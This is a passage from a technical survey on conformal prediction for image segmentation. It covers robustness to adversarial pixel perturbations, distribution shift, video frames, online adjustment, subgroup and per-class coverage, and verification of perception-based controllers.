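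### Certifying the coverage instead of the score

Smoothing takes many runs when the analyst has to estimate an average score for every image. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, avoid this by applying the smoothing theorem to the coverage probability. They add Gaussian noise once to each calibration image and once to each new image, then calibrate as usual. For a given clean image and threshold, let $\beta$ be the probability, over the noise, that the set contains the true label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, an attack of length $r$ can't lower this probability below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta) - r/\sigma)$, which is the same bound as for a vote over noisy copies. This bound is convex in $\beta$, so its average over images is at least its value at the average $\beta$. The analyst therefore only has to calibrate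 for a higher coverage than the target. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.25$, calibrating for 96.3 percent guarantees 90 percent under attack.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with this noise, the sets averaged 3.7 labels at radius 0.25 and 5.3 at radius 0.5, but contained all ten at radius 0.75. The calibration set was too small for the largest radius, which requires calibrating for 99.7 percent coverage. That takes about 370 images, and each run used only about 205.

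An earlier smoothing method, *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), needs 64 to 128 runs per image to produce sets of similar size. With a large vision transformer, it takes almost six hours to process 5,000 ImageNet images, while the single-run method takes less than three minutes. However, the single-run sets vary more with the random noise. The noise must also be fresh for every image, because an attacker who knows it can break the coverage.

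*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses the same idea to certify that an attack has not changed a label. Like Kalita and Singh's "no flip" certificate, this one needs no annotations, but it covers worst-case perturbations instead of random ones. Calibration limits the share of images that are approved despite an attack having changed their label. With this limit at 5 percent and a radius of 0.14, the method approved 56.1 percent of ImageNet images using one noisy run per image, with a measured error of 2.3 percent. Ordinary smoothing approved 70.1 percent with 1,950 runs. Both methods need another 50 runs to choose the label by vote.

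The 5 percent limit applies to all images, so the guarantee would still hold if up to 8.9 percent of the approved ones had a changed label. With smoothing, each approval certifies that particular image, apart from a small sampling error.

A simpler approach is to calibrate on attacked images. If calibration and test images undergo the same attack at the same strength, their scores are exchangeable again. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives conditions under which coverage stays within a chosen tolerance when the attack strength differs between calibration and test, and reports that adversarial training makes the prediction sets smaller.

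For segmentation, however, the choice of attack matters a great deal. In *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues attacked part of an image repeatedly, each time targeting the pixels that were still labelled correctly. Regions that seemed robust after one attack could fail under the next. A set calibrated on the first attack would have no guarantee against the second.

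None of these methods protects against an attacker who chooses which image to attack. The guarantees hold on average over clean images drawn from the calibration distribution, and an attacker who picks, for example, a street corner where the network already does badly has changed that distribution before altering any pixels.

### Robust sets for segmentation masks

Jeary and colleagues tested their method only on classification and regression. For segmentation, it would need a verifier that can bound the logits at every pixel, and the deterministic tools that Hashemi and colleagues tried on BiSeNet ran out of memory. Massena and colleagues tested their robust prediction sets only on classifiers.

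In a small experiment on Cityscapes, Zargarbashi and colleagues built masks meant to contain all the pixels of one class and allowed 15 percent of those pixels to be missing on average. To make this limit robust at radius 0.06 with $\sigma = 0.25$, the masks must be calibrated for about 10 percent instead. The number of pixels doesn't affect this adjustment because the smoothing theorem applies to the loss of the whole image, a single number between 0 and 1.

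With 100 calibration images, the robust masks missed 8.3 percent of car pixels and the ordinary masks missed 14.0 percent. For pedestrians, the robust masks missed 11.1 percent. Pedestrians occupied 1.6 percent of the average image, but the ordinary pedestrian masks covered 18.9 percent and the robust ones 25.2 percent. A driving system could do little with a mask that marks a quarter of the image as possible pedestrian. The results come from a single run, and the published table has no results for attacked images.

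The radius is also smaller than in the segmentation certificates described earlier, where even 0.17 allowed only tiny changes across a whole image.

A Lipschitz network would allow a version without noise. Suppose a pixel's set includes every label whose logit reaches a cut-off. We can then rank pixels by how far their true label's logit lies above the cut-off, and use the sorting method from the Lipschitz certificates to find the largest number of true labels that an attack could remove from a calibration image. Conformal risk control with these worst-case losses would bound the expected share of true labels missing under attack. Only an experiment could show whether the resulting masks would be small enough to use.

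### Weighting the calibration images

Coverage can also fall without an attacker, because the mix of images changes. Suppose a method's sets reach their target on 92 percent of dry street scenes and 72 percent of rainy ones. If one calibration image in ten is rainy, overall coverage is 90 percent. If the method is used in a city where half the images are rainy, coverage drops to 82 percent.

Weighted calibration corrects for this by giving more weight to the kinds of images that are more common in deployment. The weight $w(x)$ is the density ratio, meaning the probability density of image $x$ in deployment divided by its density in the calibration data. The threshold is the smallest score $q$ for which

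$$\sum_{i:\,R_i \le q} w(x_i) \;\ge\; (1-\epsilon)\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{m} w(x_i) + w(x_{\text{new}})\Big].$$

When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rank formula. Coverage is again at least $1-\epsilon$ on average over calibration sets and new images, if the weights are correct and the relation between images and their true masks has not changed.

If the example has 100 calibration images, ten of them rainy, each dry image has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each rainy one has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The calibration weights add up to 100, and a new rainy image raises the total to 105. For 90 percent coverage, the weights of the calibration scores above the threshold can total at most 5.5, which allows one rainy image or nine dry ones.

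The uneven weights make the sample less informative. Its effective size, by the common measure $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is only 36 images. Without weights, 100 images are enough for 99 percent coverage, but with weights, the set for a new rainy image would contain every label at that coverage target.

In conformal risk control, the analyst weights each calibration loss in the same way, and the correction term for the new image becomes $w(x_{\text{new}})B$ divided by the total weight. If the new image is rainy and $B=1$, this term takes up 4.8 percentage points of the permitted error instead of one.

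Weighting the old images requires knowing the density ratio, which can be difficult. In the example, the ratio depends only on how often it rains, which anyone can look up. For a new scanner, the analyst would have to estimate it from the images, usually by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones. But a classifier can often recognize a scanner perfectly from its noise pattern. The estimated weights of the old images are then close to zero, and every new image gets a set containing all labels. This result is correct if the old images provide no evidence about the new ones, but it is useless to the hospital. Weights also don't help if the new hospital's annotators draw tumour outlines differently, because the same image would then have a different true mask.

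### Calibrating for every distribution within a given distance

If the density ratio is unknown, the analyst can instead require coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. This requirement gives little protection against attackers, but it can account for ordinary shifts.

Take a ball of Kullback–Leibler radius $\rho$, and let $c$ be the coverage of a threshold on data like the calibration data. For a distribution in the ball, the coverage $z$ must satisfy

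$$z \ln\frac{z}{c} + (1-z)\ln\frac{1-z}{1-c} \;\le\; \rho .$$

The worst-case coverage is the smallest $z$ that satisfies this condition, and the analyst raises $c$ until that coverage reaches the target. Like the smoothing bound, the worst-case coverage is convex in $c$, so the guarantee also holds on average over calibration sets.

An increase in the share of rainy images from 10 to 20 percent has a divergence of 0.044. To guarantee 90 percent coverage for every shift of that size, the analyst has to calibrate for 96.6 percent, which takes at least 29 images. An increase to 50 percent has a divergence of 0.51 and requires calibrating for 99.977 percent. That takes about 4,260 images, whereas 100 were enough for weighted calibration. The ball requires so many images because it also contains distributions that put all the extra probability on the images where the method fails. $\rho$ is also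 hard to choose because nobody knows in advance how far a new scanner's images will lie from the old ones.

A different kind of ball allows small changes to most images and arbitrary changes to a few. Massena and colleagues cite a 2025 framework of this kind by Aolaritei and colleagues, based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. If at most 3 percent of images change arbitrarily and the scores of the others rise by at most $b$, the analyst can cover at least 90 percent of new images by calibrating for 93 percent and adding $b$ to the threshold. Finding a valid $b$ is the same problem as bounding the effect of an attack.

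### How much coverage segmentation methods lose

Few published studies measure how much conformal coverage a segmentation method loses when the scanner or weather changes or the images are corrupted. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* comes closest. After its experiments on Lisbon street scenes, it applies the same three networks and the same rejection of uncertain pixels to COCO photographs, using the classes person, car, bus and background.

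With a target error of 5 percent, about 2 percent of the accepted background pixels were wrong. The networks accepted 42 to 52 percent of person pixels, and 10 to 12 percent of those were wrong. They accepted 6 to 10 percent of car pixels, and 18 to 22 percent of those were wrong. The paper concludes that a shift between datasets weakens the method and that operators need to monitor and recalibrate it.

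The thresholds differ from those for Lisbon, so these figures do not measure the loss from leaving a threshold unchanged. The difference suggests that the researchers refitted the thresholds on COCO. If so, the method missed its target even after recalibration. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. DINOv2's listed precision and recall for buses are both about 0.1 percent, but the calibration results imply that about 9 percent of bus pixels were both accepted and correct.

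Accuracy measurements show that different disturbances affect different networks. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues compared 14 segmentation networks on Cityscapes with only part of each image corrupted. Transformer-based networks were robust to natural corruptions but highly vulnerable to attacks, while convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern. The researchers attribute the transformers' weakness to global attention, which lets a change in one region influence labels elsewhere. A network that passes a test with simulated snow could therefore fail under an attack, and vice versa.

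The most dependable remedy for a lasting change is to calibrate again on newly annotated images, although the labelling takes many hours.

### Video frames are not independent samples

A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 9,000 frames in five minutes, but they contain far less information than 9,000 separate photographs. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves less than half a metre between frames, so if the network mislabels a parked lorry in one frame, it will probably mislabel it in the next.

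Suppose the analyst records whether the set missed its target in each frame, and the correlation between records $k$ frames apart is $0.99^k$. The average over 9,000 frames is then about as uncertain as the average over 45 independent ones. The frames are also not exchangeable, because shuffling them would remove the resemblance between neighbours.

Using whole drives as the calibration samples restores the guarantee if the drives are exchangeable. But the guarantee then applies to the average over a new drive, and guaranteeing an error rate of 1 percent requires at least 99 annotated drives. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation* keeps each video sequence entirely within the training, calibration or test data, so that near-identical frames don't end up in different sets.

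### What online adjustment guarantees

Online adjustment, also called adaptive conformal inference, drops the assumption of exchangeability altogether. It changes the set size after every frame in response to the latest error. If $L_t$ is the share of true labels missing in frame $t$ and $\epsilon$ is the target, the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,(L_t - \epsilon).$$

As before, a label enters a pixel's set when its softmax score is at least $1-\theta$. The sets grow after a frame with too many missing labels and shrink after one with few, and the step size $\eta$ determines how quickly.

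The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. Over $T$ frames, the total of $L_t - \epsilon$ equals $(\theta_{T+1}-\theta_1)/\eta$. Once $\theta$ reaches 1, the sets contain every label and the loss is zero, so $\theta$ falls again and can never exceed $1+\eta$. Hence

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t \;\le\; \epsilon + \frac{1+\eta-\theta_1}{\eta T}.$$

This bound is deterministic and holds for every sequence of frames, even one chosen by an opponent. With a target of 5 percent, a step size of 0.01 and a starting value of 0.5, the average loss is at most 7.8 percent after one minute of video and 5.6 percent after five.

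The bound permits errors to occur all at once, so an average of 5 percent over five minutes could mean missing every true label for 15 seconds. Suppose the car enters a tunnel where the sets miss every true label until $\theta$ reaches 0.99. Starting from 0.5, the rule takes 52 frames to reach that value, or 1.7 seconds, during which the car travels 24 metres. A step size of 0.1 would shorten this to six frames but make the sets fluctuate more in ordinary traffic. A method could even meet a 5 percent target by returning every label in 95 percent of frames and none in the rest.

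The rule also needs the true mask after each frame, which a moving car doesn't have. Later frames or a laser scanner might supply some labels, but the bound would then apply to disagreement with those labels rather than with the true masks. The rule suits hospitals better if a radiologist corrects each mask before using it. $T$ is then the number of corrected scans, which grows slowly. After 500 scans, a step size of 0.01 guarantees only that the average loss is at most 15 percent, while a step size of 0.1 lowers the bound to 6.2 percent.

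### Verification starts again for every image

Robustness verification by sampling avoids these problems because its calibration samples are perturbed copies of a single image, but it has to be repeated for each new image.

The fastest segmentation analysis by Hashemi and colleagues, which used the plain box on Cityscapes, took 3.5 minutes per image. At that speed, analyzing one minute of video (1,800 frames) would take 105 hours. At the speed of the CamVid analysis with clipping, it would take 23 days. These speeds limit the method to offline analysis of selected images.

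A certificate for one frame usually doesn't extend to the next. If every colour channel of every pixel in a CamVid image changes by one grey level, the new image is a distance of 5.6 from the original, about ten times the largest radius in the CamVid experiments. Two successive frames from a moving car typically differ by more than that.

A sample of images can still support a limited prediction about others. Suppose an analyst has computed the robustness values of 200 images and the next image is exchangeable with them. By the rank formula, the next image's robustness value would have a 95 percent probability of being at least the tenth-lowest of the 200. An engineer would learn more about weak cases from this than from the average over 200 images that Hashemi and colleagues report. But the prediction doesn't identify which pixels of the new image would be robust, and like conformal segmentation,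 it depends on new images resembling the old ones.

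## What an average guarantee conceals

A valid guarantee can fail for the cases that matter most, even if new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Coverage is an average over images, and a missed-pixel rate also averages over the pixels in each image. Good results on easy scenes and large objects can therefore offset complete failures on other scenes and objects.

### Good coverage by day, poor coverage at night

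Suppose an analyst has 1,000 annotated street scenes, 100 of them filmed at night, and wants 90 percent coverage. The rank formula puts the threshold at the 901st smallest score. The network makes more mistakes in the dark, so night scenes account for more than half of the scores above it:

| | Calibration images | Within the shared threshold | Within separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 856 (95%) | 811 (90%) |
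| Night | 100 | 45 (45%) | 91 (91%) |
| All | 1,000 | 901 (90%) | 902 (90%) |

The shared threshold gives the promised coverage overall, but someone who drives only at night gets about 45 percent. Night coverage could be zero, because a 90 percent guarantee allows failure on one image in ten.

Calibrating day and night scenes separately brings both groups to 90 percent coverage by enlarging the night sets and shrinking the day sets. This works because the night scenes are exchangeable with one another. Statisticians call this method Mondrian conformal prediction, and according to *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025), it gives exact coverage in finite samples for any groups that do not overlap.

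Nine night scenes are enough for a finite threshold at 90 percent coverage, but about 13 percent of calibration sets of that size give coverage below 80 percent.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found a similar imbalance on HAM10K, a collection of skin images. The prediction sets met their overall coverage target, but they covered common moles more often than required and covered every other class, including melanoma, less often than required.

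### Why no method can promise coverage for every image

An ideal guarantee would hold separately for each image $x$, whatever the distribution of images and true labels:

$$\Pr\left[\,Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\,\right] \ge 1-\epsilon .$$

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates an earlier proof that this is impossible in any useful form. When the prediction is a number, such as a patient's change in blood pressure, a method that satisfies the condition for every distribution produces intervals with infinite expected length at almost every $x$ that has zero probability of occurring exactly.

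The reason is that a finite calibration set almost certainly contains nothing from a small enough neighbourhood of $x$, so the true answer there could be anything without changing the data the analyst sees. To guarantee coverage whatever the true answer is, the prediction set must include each possible answer with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. By the same argument, a prediction set for a choice among 12 classes would need at least 10.8 labels on average at 90 percent coverage. Digital images take finitely many values, so no image has a probability of exactly zero, but the argument still holds if the calibration set is very unlikely to contain the same image.

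Even coverage is still possible under the theorem, which only rules out guaranteeing it without assumptions. If the relation between images and labels changes smoothly, for example, some methods approach the target coverage for each image as the sample grows.

A weaker goal is coverage of $1-\epsilon$ in every subgroup that makes up at least a share $s$ of all images. A crude way to achieve this is to calibrate for overall coverage of $1-\epsilon s$. Even if all the failures then fall in one subgroup, they make up at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of it. For 90 percent coverage in every possible tenth of the images, the analyst has to calibrate for 99 percent. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can give substantially shorter intervals on average. Calibrating for such high coverage can make the prediction sets much less informative. On the LoveDA aerial images, the sets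 for a 1 percent error target ruled out very few labels.

The solution is to name the groups in advance. They may overlap, as when a rainy night scene belongs to both "rain" and "night". In the method of Barber and colleagues, the analyst computes a threshold for every group that is common enough, with a small correction, and gives each image the highest threshold among its groups.

The collection of groups can't be too rich, though, as measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can split in every possible way. Guaranteeing coverage among "images similar to this one" would require a group for every ball of images around every centre. In $d$ dimensions these balls have a VC dimension of $d+1$, which is 2,073,601 for a CamVid image. Barber and colleagues show that the crude solution is then essentially the best available to methods that assume only exchangeability,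 unless the analyst has more than about a million annotated images. Groups defined by a few descriptors, such as weather and time of day, need far fewer images.

### Small objects in a large average

A distant pedestrian might cover 400 pixels in a scene with 100,000 foreground pixels. Missing the pedestrian completely adds only 0.4 percentage points to the missed-pixel rate, so a limit of 5 percent would allow 12 such pedestrians to be missed. An overall limit would have to be 0.04 percent to ensure that at most a tenth of this pedestrian is missed. A separate limit for the pedestrian class helps only partly, because someone close to the camera may cover 40,000 pixels, and the distant pedestrian is then about 1 percent of the class.

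*Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (2025) bounds the missed share with a stated probability, not just on average. This limits how often a scan can have a large missed share, but a small lesion next to a large one still contributes little to that share.

The robustness value has the same weakness. In the Cityscapes comparison, the plain box left at most 0.076 percent of pixels uncertified, or about 1,600 pixels per image, enough to cover four distant pedestrians. Because the guarantee covers all robust pixels jointly, the analyst can expose such gaps by reporting the robust share of each object separately, without new calibration or a correction for multiple tests. Finding a pedestrian that the network has labelled as building still requires an annotation.

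An average guarantee can also hide failures on rare kinds of perturbation. If one random draw in a thousand is a rotation and the rest are sensor noise, a 99.9 percent guarantee can hold even if every rotation produces an output outside the set. The analyst can calibrate rotations separately with little extra work, since each extra sample takes one network run and no annotation.

### Separate limits near and far from the outline

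Paul and colleagues measured how much an average over pixels can hide in medical images. Their system leaves the network's mask unchanged and marks pixels that a reviewer should check. Calibration limits the average share of wrong pixels left unmarked to 20 percent. Most wrong pixels lie along the outline of the predicted lesion, where a reviewer would look anyway. Errors further away include spurious detections and missed parts of lesions. The researchers compared one shared threshold with separate thresholds for a band within five pixels of the outline and for the rest of the image:

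| | Skin, shared | Skin, separate | Ultrasound, shared | Ultrasound, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors left unmarked | 18.1% | 19.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% |
| Errors near the outline | 13.7% | 18.8% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Errors elsewhere | 31.8% | 19.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Share of image marked | 9.8% | 11.4% | 15.1% | 20.0% |

The shared threshold met its target by marking more of the outline than necessary. Even with its limit halved to 10 percent, it left 18.8 percent of the distant errors unmarked on skin images and 23.1 percent on ultrasound images. Separate thresholds largely solved the problem, but they increased the area to review unevenly. They marked more than 38.5 percent of the picture in one ultrasound image in 20.

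They also left less data for calibration, because only 128 of the 324 skin images and 49 of the 97 ultrasound images set aside for it had errors away from the outline. The ultrasound collection doesn't identify patients, so the guarantee there also depends on its images being independent.

Calibration can count objects instead of pixels. Paul and colleagues added a rule whose loss is the share of larger error patches that the system fails to flag. A patch counts as flagged if the system marks at least a tenth of it. On skin images, this rule raised the share of missed lesion patches that were flagged from 81.8 to 89.7 percent, and the marked area grew by 1.5 percentage points.

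*Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* calibrates on queried objects, so its guarantee depends on how users pick them. If users pick pixels at random, a lorry covering 40,000 pixels gets 100 times as many queries as a pedestrian covering 400. Drawing one query per object would give both the same weight.

No threshold helps much if the network doesn't respond to an object at all. Paul and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zheng and Ray in which, for this reason, a global threshold could limit the missed tumour volume but not the number of missed lesions. Paul and colleagues' own system failed on a small breast lesion that the network missed, because the map of likely errors responded only weakly there.

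Better training may help, but the measured gain is small under a strict test. *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026) adds a training term for individual lesions. The test counted a lesion as found only if the mask covered half of it. In one collection, the network trained with this term found 76.0 percent of small lesions, compared with 74.8 to 75.0 percent for networks trained with an alternative family of losses.

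### One threshold per class

Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, tested class-wise calibration on 12 abdominal organs. They wanted the network to miss, on average over patients, at most 5 or 10 percent of each organ's voxels (three-dimensional pixels). With one threshold for all organs, five or six of the 12 exceeded the limit, although the calibration and test scans came from the same collection. With separate thresholds, every organ stayed within the limit in at least 95 percent of random splits.

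The thresholds ranged from 0.892 for the liver to 0.024 for the duodenum. The threshold was zero for both adrenal glands, which are very small, so the mask for each was the entire scan, which contained the whole gland but was useless.

Each threshold needs the usual minimum number of calibration scans, such as 9 for average control at the 10 percent limit, and only scans that contain the organ count. Producing useful masks can take many more scans. Adhikary and colleagues used a second collection to measure how many scans were needed to meet the 10 percent limit with 90 percent confidence while keeping at least half of the marked voxels inside the organ. With their most efficient rule, 25 scans were enough for six organs, including the liver and kidneys. The pancreas needed about 40 and the oesophagus about 80. The gallbladder, duodenum and adrenal glands did not meet that standard with up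 to 100 scans.

These limits apply to each organ separately. Making them hold for all 12 at once, with the same overall confidence, roughly doubled the number of scans required.

Even a guarantee for one organ is an average over patients. With average control and 25 calibration scans, the mean loss stayed below 10 percent, but for the worst organ, 17.4 percent of scans had a loss above that level. In the worst gallbladder and right-kidney cases, the mask missed almost the whole organ. High-probability control reduced the share of scans with a loss above 10 percent to at most 1.0 percent, in part because it produced larger masks.

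Rare classes take a lot of work to annotate. Suppose a class appears in one street scene in 50 and the analyst wants a missed-pixel rate of at most 1 percent. That requires at least 99 scenes that contain the class, so someone has to look through about 5,000. The annotator can skip the other scenes and outline only that class, since the loss ignores other pixels. But the analyst can't use the network to find the scenes, because that would leave out the ones where the network missed the class.

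Methods for classifiers that have too few examples per class give up part of the guarantee:

- *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes grouping classes with similar scores under one threshold. This protects the group but not each class in it.
- *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) estimates a threshold for a class without calibration data from a description of the class. It guarantees only overall coverage. With fewer than about 35 test examples per class, even someone who could see the test labels couldn't improve coverage of the worst class.
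- *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) guarantees the unweighted average of the class coverages, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. With 19 classes, an average of 90 percent still allows 95 percent coverage for 18 of them and none for the last.

### Groups chosen for a controller

If a network's output steers a vehicle, the best groups limit how far errors can push the vehicle off course. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) choose groups this way in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. One of their test cases is Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first gain speed on the opposite slope. A neural network estimates the car's position from an image, and blur makes the network's errors much larger at some positions than at others.

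The method divides the positions into regions. Within each region, the nonconformity score of a trajectory is its largest position error there, and calibration turns these scores into an error bound for the region. For the bounds to hold along 95 percent of whole trajectories, the regions' failure probabilities must add up to at most 5 percent. A search algorithm chooses the regions using separate data. It favours tight bounds where the car spends most time and early in the trajectory, because early errors accumulate. A worst-case reachability analysis then computes where the car could go if its position errors stay within these bounds.

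With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21 percent smaller in total than the best ones from the time-based method of Cleaveland and colleagues. The error bounds held on 95.2 percent of test trajectories, compared with 94.2 percent. But the analysis took 256 hours instead of 48, because a reachable set that touches several regions has to be split. On a model racing car with a laser scanner instead of a camera, the gain was much smaller. The analysis guaranteed a distance of about 21 centimetres from the wall, compared with 20 for the time-based method.

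Using more regions also requires more data. If seven regions share the 5 percent equally, each needs at least 139 trajectories passing through it for a finite error bound, whereas a single region would need 19. Geng and colleagues suggest merging any region that no trajectory visits with the neighbouring region that has the lowest bound. A position absent from the data would then get an optimistic bound without evidence, and the 95 percent guarantee could still hold because so few trajectories go there.
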